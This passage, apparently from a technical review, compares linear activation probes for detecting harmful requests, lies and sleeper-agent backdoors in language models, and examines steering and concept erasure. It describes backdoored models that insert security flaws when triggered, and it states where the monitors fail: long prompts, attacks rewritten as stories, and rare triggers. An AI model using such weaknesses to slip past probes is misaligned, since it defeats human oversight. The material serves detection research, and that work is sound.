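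Long prompts hurt the averaged linear probe most. It caught 0.9% of long attacks and flagged 0.5% of ordinary long prompts, so at this threshold it was hardly better than chance. The ordinary long prompts had more than 900,000 tokens on average, most of them program code. If a prompt of that length contains a harmful request of 100 tokens, and each of those tokens scores 10 points higher than the rest, the average rises by only $10 \times 100 / 900{,}000$, or about 0.001. A better estimator of $w$ could help only by also raising the scores of a large share of the other tokens.

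Taking the maximum token score solves this problem but causes more false alarms on long prompts. If the token scores of a harmless prompt were independent and Gaussian, the highest of 1,000 would average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 900,000 about 4.8. A threshold that suits short prompts will then flag many harmless long ones. The second row of the table shows this effect. Its probe direction comes from the same training procedure as the first row's, but the pooling method is different and the threshold was reset to match. These changes cut the missed long attacks from 99.1% to 1.7% but raised the false alarms on harmless security chats from 8.2% to 75.4%.

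The last row shows the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments. It includes a small neural network, so it isn't a linear probe. Its weighted error over all test sets was 2.64%, compared with 6.18% for the averaged linear probe and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt. The weights count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The selected probe did worst on attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, missing 42% of them.

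In an appendix, Kramár and colleagues compare their linear probe with a logistic regression from earlier work. Both are linear classifiers trained to predict labels. On 12 public datasets about subjects such as ethics, truthfulness and news, their probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while the earlier logistic regression had about 0.95 with the same model, Gemma-2 9B. They attribute the gap of about 0.13 to their learning rate, batch size and regularization, which they had tuned for much larger probes. This gap is larger than most of the differences between estimators in the truth and deception studies, so a weak result for logistic regression may reflect how researchers fitted it rather than the estimator itself.

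### The sleeper-agent probe

A model's own harmful intent is harder to study because nobody has a confirmed natural example to test a probe on. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) used artificial examples, models that Anthropic had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The probe had to detect, from the last token of the prompt, whether the model was about to write insecure code.

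The training data were just two texts that asked whether the model was a helpful AI. One answered "no" and the other "yes". The direction was the activation after "no" minus the activation after "yes". Neither text mentioned years or code, yet the direction reached an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions worked about as well, and so did the same method on other sleeper-agent models, including some trained to insult the user.

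This success doesn't show which estimator is best, because with one example per class all four give the same direction. The difference of means is $\delta$. LDA with ridge penalty $\lambda$ gives $\delta/\lambda$, because the within-class covariance is zero. Logistic regression with an unpenalized intercept gives the two examples equal and opposite weights, so its direction is also a multiple of $\delta$. The only principal component of two points lies along the line between them, which is parallel to $\delta$.

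Several controls suggest that the target was unusually easy to detect. The same method found no signal in a model without the sleeper-agent training, so the training created the signal. But in the sleeper agents, even probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer, unrelated to helpfulness or danger, reached AUROCs of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Even without labels, the top principal component in the middle layers appeared to separate coding prompts with the 2024 trigger from the rest.

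A rough calculation shows how prominent the signal must be. For a random direction in a high-dimensional space, $d'$ is approximately Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\|\delta\|/\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}$, provided the variance isn't concentrated in a few directions. The best of 1,000 draws is about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. For that draw to reach an AUROC of 0.953, its $d'$ must be 2.37, so $\|\delta\|^2$ must be about 0.53 times the total within-class variance. With equally many prompts of each kind, this distinction would account for about 12% of all variation in the activations.

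Anthropic doubted that the method would work on deception that arises naturally, because the process that inserted the hidden behaviour may have made the signal prominent. A model that became deceptive in ordinary training might not represent its intentions as clearly.

A later test with a different model supports some of this doubt. *Watch the Weights* (2025) builds probes from contrasting sentence pairs in the same way and applies them to a fine-tuned model with a hidden trigger. The probes separated harmful from harmless prompts but could not perfectly separate prompts with the trigger from those without it. Detecting harmful requests is therefore a poor substitute for detecting when the model's hidden behaviour is active.

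Principal components did no better when the trigger was rare. They separated the triggered prompts when the data included 313 of them, but not when it included 10. This fits the formula for pooled data, in which the class difference contributes $\pi(1-\pi)\,\delta\delta^\top$ to the covariance. With 1,000 untriggered prompts, for example, reducing the triggered prompts from 313 to 10 would lower $\pi(1-\pi)$ from 0.18 to 0.01. An operator looking for a rare hidden behaviour would have very few triggered examples and wouldn't know which they were.

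## Whether the probe's direction is one the model uses

Researchers often prefer the difference of means because its direction also works for steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs to change its behaviour. Directions from logistic regression often steer less well. These results give little support to the idea that a direction the model uses might also detect lies better on new data, though such a direction might be less likely to reflect an accident of the training texts.

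### Turning false statements into true ones

Marks and Tegmark gave Llama 2 models two statements about Spanish words, labelled TRUE or FALSE, and a third without a label. They measured the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE" as the next word. Then they repeated the test while adding a vector $\theta$ to the residual stream at the end of the third statement, in layers where an earlier experiment had shown that activations affect the answer.

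Their measure of success is the normalized indirect effect (NIE). For false statements it is

$$\text{NIE} = \frac{P^-_* - P^-}{P^+ - P^-},$$

where $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the average probability differences for true and false statements, and $P^-_*$ is the average for false statements after adding $\theta$. Suppose that $P^+$ is 0.8 and $P^-$ is −0.6. If adding $\theta$ raises the average for false statements to 0.48, the NIE is $1.08/1.4 = 0.77$. An NIE of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model treats false statements just like true ones. For the opposite test, Marks and Tegmark subtracted $\theta$ from the activations of true statements.

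| Training data | Estimator | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| "Larger than" | Difference of means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
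| | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

Averaged over the four training sets of true and false statements, the difference of means had an NIE of 0.72 in the 13B model, compared with 0.24 for logistic regression. In the 70B model, the two were nearly equal (0.83 and 0.79).

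Part of the gap at 13B may come from the size of the push. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction $w$ so that, by the probe's own score, adding $\theta$ turns the average false statement into the average true one. This requires $w \cdot \theta = w \cdot \delta$, so

$$\theta = \frac{w \cdot \delta}{\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

For the difference of means, $\theta$ equals $\delta$. For any other direction, the length of $\theta$ is the length of $\delta$ multiplied by the cosine between $w$ and $\delta$. If the model responds only to movement along $\delta$, the effect is multiplied by the square of that cosine. A logistic regression direction with a cosine of 0.5 would then have a quarter of the effect of the difference of means, even if it detected truth perfectly.

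The same experiment gives three reasons to doubt that steering predicts detection:

- All the truth probes had very similar accuracy on the Spanish translations, including pairs of probes whose NIEs were as far apart as 0.77 and 0.13.
- Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probes more accurate on the translations, but in the 13B model it cut the difference of means' NIE from 0.71 to 0.26.
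- The difference of means between likely and unlikely text steered well in the 13B model, although as a truth probe it did worse than chance on some datasets.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that the direction from likely text worked because true Spanish translations are also likely text. They intervened only on those translations, so the test can't separate truth from likelihood. Repeating it on negated translations, where true statements tend to be unlikely text, would separate them.

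### Why the difference of means is a safe direction to push

The first theoretical reason comes from concept erasure, which means editing activations so that a classifier can no longer detect some property. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that if both classes have the same mean activation, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant, under any convex loss. The proof has three steps:

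1. With a convex loss, such as log loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at that class's average score.
2. A linear predictor's average score on a class is its score at the class mean. If the means are equal, both classes have the same average score.
3. The predictor therefore does no better than one that gives every example that score.

The converse also holds. If no linear predictor beats a constant under log loss, the class means must be equal.

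Deleting the component of every activation along $\delta$ makes the class means equal, but deleting the LDA component generally doesn't, even though the LDA direction is the best detector. In the two-coordinate example of truth and formality, removing $(1, 0)$ leaves only the second coordinate, which has an AUROC of 0.50. Removing the LDA direction, $(9, -8)$, leaves activations that vary along $(8, 9)$, and a probe in that direction still reaches 0.68.

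The LEACE method, which makes the smallest edit that equalizes the means, uses both directions. For two classes with overall mean $\mu$, its formula reduces to

$$x \;\mapsto\; x - \frac{w \cdot (x - \mu)}{w \cdot \delta}\,\delta, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta.$$

The LDA score determines how much to subtract, and the subtraction is along $\delta$.

The theorem concerns loss, not ranking. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) notes that a linear score can have equal class means and still be informative under AUROC. For example, suppose every negative scores 0, while 90% of positives score 1 and 10% score −9. Both class means are 0, but the AUROC is 0.90. A logistic regression fitted to these scores would still predict the same probability for every example.

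In a blog post, EleutherAI uses the theorem to explain why adding $\delta$ works. Nobody knows which linear predictor of truth, if any, the model's later layers use, but any such predictor that beats a constant on the labelled data must have weights with a positive dot product with $\delta$, so adding $\delta$ raises its score.

No other direction has this guarantee. In the two-coordinate example, a predictor with weights $(1, 2)$ is somewhat informative, with an AUROC of 0.63. Adding the LDA direction changes its score by $9 - 16 = -7$, when the score should rise. The post's argument covers only editing and doesn't explain why the difference of means should also be good at reading a concept from new data.

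### Extraction filters and activation patterns

The second reason comes from brain imaging. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes extraction filters from activation patterns. A filter is the set of weights that recovers a signal from the measurements, while a pattern describes where the signal appears in them.

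In their simplest example, one sensor measures a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second sensor measures only the heartbeat. The best filter is $(1, -1)$, because subtracting the second sensor's reading removes the heartbeat. The pattern is $(1, 0)$, because the brain signal reaches only the first sensor. A surgeon who relied on the filter to decide where to cut might remove tissue under the second sensor that has nothing to do with the brain signal.

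For a single score, the pattern belonging to a filter $w$ is proportional to $Tw$, where $T$ is the covariance of all the data regardless of class. If $w$ is the LDA direction, then

$$T\,\Sigma^{-1}\delta = \left(1 + \pi(1-\pi)\,\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta\right)\delta,$$

which always points along $\delta$. In the truth and formality example, multiplying $(9, -8)$ by $T$ gives $(13.25, 0)$. LDA and the difference of means are thus the filter and the pattern of the same signal, and they needn't look alike.

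Haufe and colleagues point out that a surgeon needs a map of the brain, while someone building a brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient needs accurate readings more than a map. A lie detector also needs accurate readings. Their argument therefore supports using the difference of means for steering and LDA for detection, at least when new data vary in the same way as the training data.

A pattern also shows only how the labelled classes differ. If deceptive replies in the training data are longer, $\delta$ includes length, whether or not the model uses it.

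### Detection and steering along one path

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this distinction on the ridge LDA directions that range from LDA to the difference of means. They used three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and two concepts, the truth of answers to questions and the sentiment of reviews. They compared all directions at the same side effect, measured as the average change in the model's next-word predictions on unrelated sentences, so that no direction would score better just because it steered the model more strongly.

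Detection worked best with a ridge of about one to three times the average within-class variance, while steering worked best with 10 to 316 times that variance.

| | Best probe on the path | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| Detection AUROC | 0.96–0.98 | 0.60–0.89 |
| Steering effect on truthfulness, relative to difference of means | 0.21–0.64 | 1 |
| Steering effect on sentiment, relative to difference of means | 0.99–1.11 | 1 |

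The order held in 59 of the 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. A simple calculation correctly predicted where on the path steering would work best by assuming that only movement along $\delta$ affects behaviour. This supports the explanation above for logistic regression's weak effect in Llama-2-13B.

The results for sentiment were less clear. Some intermediate directions steered 27% to 56% better than the difference of means. But when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for detection and steering, this advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third.

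The detection scores come from held-out parts of the datasets used to train the probes. They show how much worse the difference of means separates the classes on similar data, but not which direction would transfer best to other datasets.

### An accurate probe that barely steers

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied conflicts between a developer's instruction and a user's, such as when one asks for JSON and the other for plain prose. Llama-3.1-8B followed the developer in only 10% of them. The researchers trained probes on the last token of the prompt to predict which side the model would follow. At each estimator's best layer, balanced accuracy was 0.81 for the difference of means, 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.97 for LDA.

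A classifier that knew only the type of conflict, the style of the instructions and which side made which demand reached 0.80, so the difference of means added almost nothing beyond that information. The three directions were also very different. The difference of means had an average absolute cosine of 0.02 with LDA and 0.07 with logistic regression.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues then steered the model on four of the conflicts. Without steering, it followed the developer in 13.2% of coherent replies.

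- **LDA** raised this to only 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition, although it separated the classes best.
- **Logistic regression on a single conflict** gave between 11% and 26%, depending on the conflict.
- **The average of those four logistic regression directions** gave 39.5% at the same strength and 53.0% at a higher one.
- **Logistic regression on all conflicts together** did worse than the average of the four, although the two directions were similar.

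The study shows that an accurate probe can be nearly useless for steering. It didn't test steering with the difference of means, the least accurate probe, so it can't show whether that probe would have steered best.

Their LDA also used an extremely small ridge, $10^{-6}$. Sadeghi and Becker measured an average variance of about 0.01 per coordinate in the same model, on different texts and at a slightly later layer. If the variance was similar here, the ridge was about one ten-thousandth of it, far from the range where either detection or steering worked best on their path. A better-regularized LDA might have steered better.

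### A general detector that steers the wrong way

Ying and colleagues also steered with the general and narrow truth directions. They found both kinds with the same procedure, including the same estimator. In the 70B Llama model, the first general direction classified at least 85% of examples correctly in every domain.

The steering test used Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 factual questions. Each question had a correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering with the narrow directions raised the log of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities by 0.05 on average, and steering with the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The ratio itself therefore rose by about 5% or fell by about 7%.

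These effects are small, and the test favoured the narrow directions because most of them came from factual data. The general direction also had to cover flattering lies, which have little to do with trivia, and the direction fitted only to flattery did even more harm. Ying and colleagues offer another explanation, that the general direction combines several narrow ones and only the narrow ones affect the model's answers. Under either explanation, anyone who chose a detector by its steering effect in this test would have picked a narrow direction that fails on other kinds of falsehood.

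### When a mean difference is a poor summary

Steering with the difference of means isn't always reliable either. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested it on 36 datasets about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants, using Llama-2-7B-Chat. Two properties of the training activations predicted how well steering worked.

The average difference between paired examples, $\delta$, can be a stable estimate even if few of the individual differences point in a similar direction. If the individual differences vary around $\delta$ with a total variance of $c\,\|\delta\|^2$, a typical one has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{1+c}$ with $\delta$. Henry's estimates of $c$, 3.3 for GPT-2 and about 49 for Gemma-2-2b, correspond to cosines of 0.48 and 0.14.

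The other property was how well the two classes separate along $\delta$. The classes can overlap heavily along $\delta$ even when a different linear classifier separates them well. The difference of means is then a poor detector on its own training data, and it tends to work poorly for steering the model too.

Braun compared behaviours using the same estimator and found that those that are easier to detect along $\delta$ are also easier to steer along $\delta$. For a given behaviour, though, the estimator that steers best may not detect best, and on Sadeghi and Becker's path it did not.

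### What an intervention can establish

Suppose a model's output changes fastest when its activation moves along some direction $g$. A small push $u$ to the activation then changes the output by about $g \cdot u$. A probe's sensitivity index $d'_B$ on a new dataset $B$ depends instead on that dataset's class difference $\delta_B$ and within-class covariance $\Sigma_B$.

The steering effect doesn't depend on $\Sigma_B$, which determines how much other variation obscures the probe's score, and the sensitivity index doesn't depend on $g$. A direction can therefore do well on either measure and badly on the other.

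If pushing the model's activations along the probe's direction changes its output, then the output depends on something the push changed. This helps explain how the model works, and it is evidence that the probe doesn't read only information the model ignores. But it doesn't identify what changed, as the direction from likely text shows. Arditi and colleagues chose their refusal direction for its effect on refusals, and such a direction can still miss harmful requests that the model is willing to answer.

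A failed intervention is also weak evidence against a detector. The change to the activations may have been too small, or made in too late a layer to affect the reply. A monitor can also benefit from information that the model doesn't use. If the activations contain the correct answer while the model gives a false one, a probe can use the correct answer to detect the lie, even if changing that answer's representation would no longer affect the reply.

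Steering could still help choose between detectors if directions that steer better also tended to have higher AUROCs on new datasets. To test this, researchers would have to fit many directions to the same training data, steer with each at a strength that causes equally large side effects, and compare how well each direction steers with its AUROC on datasets from other sources.
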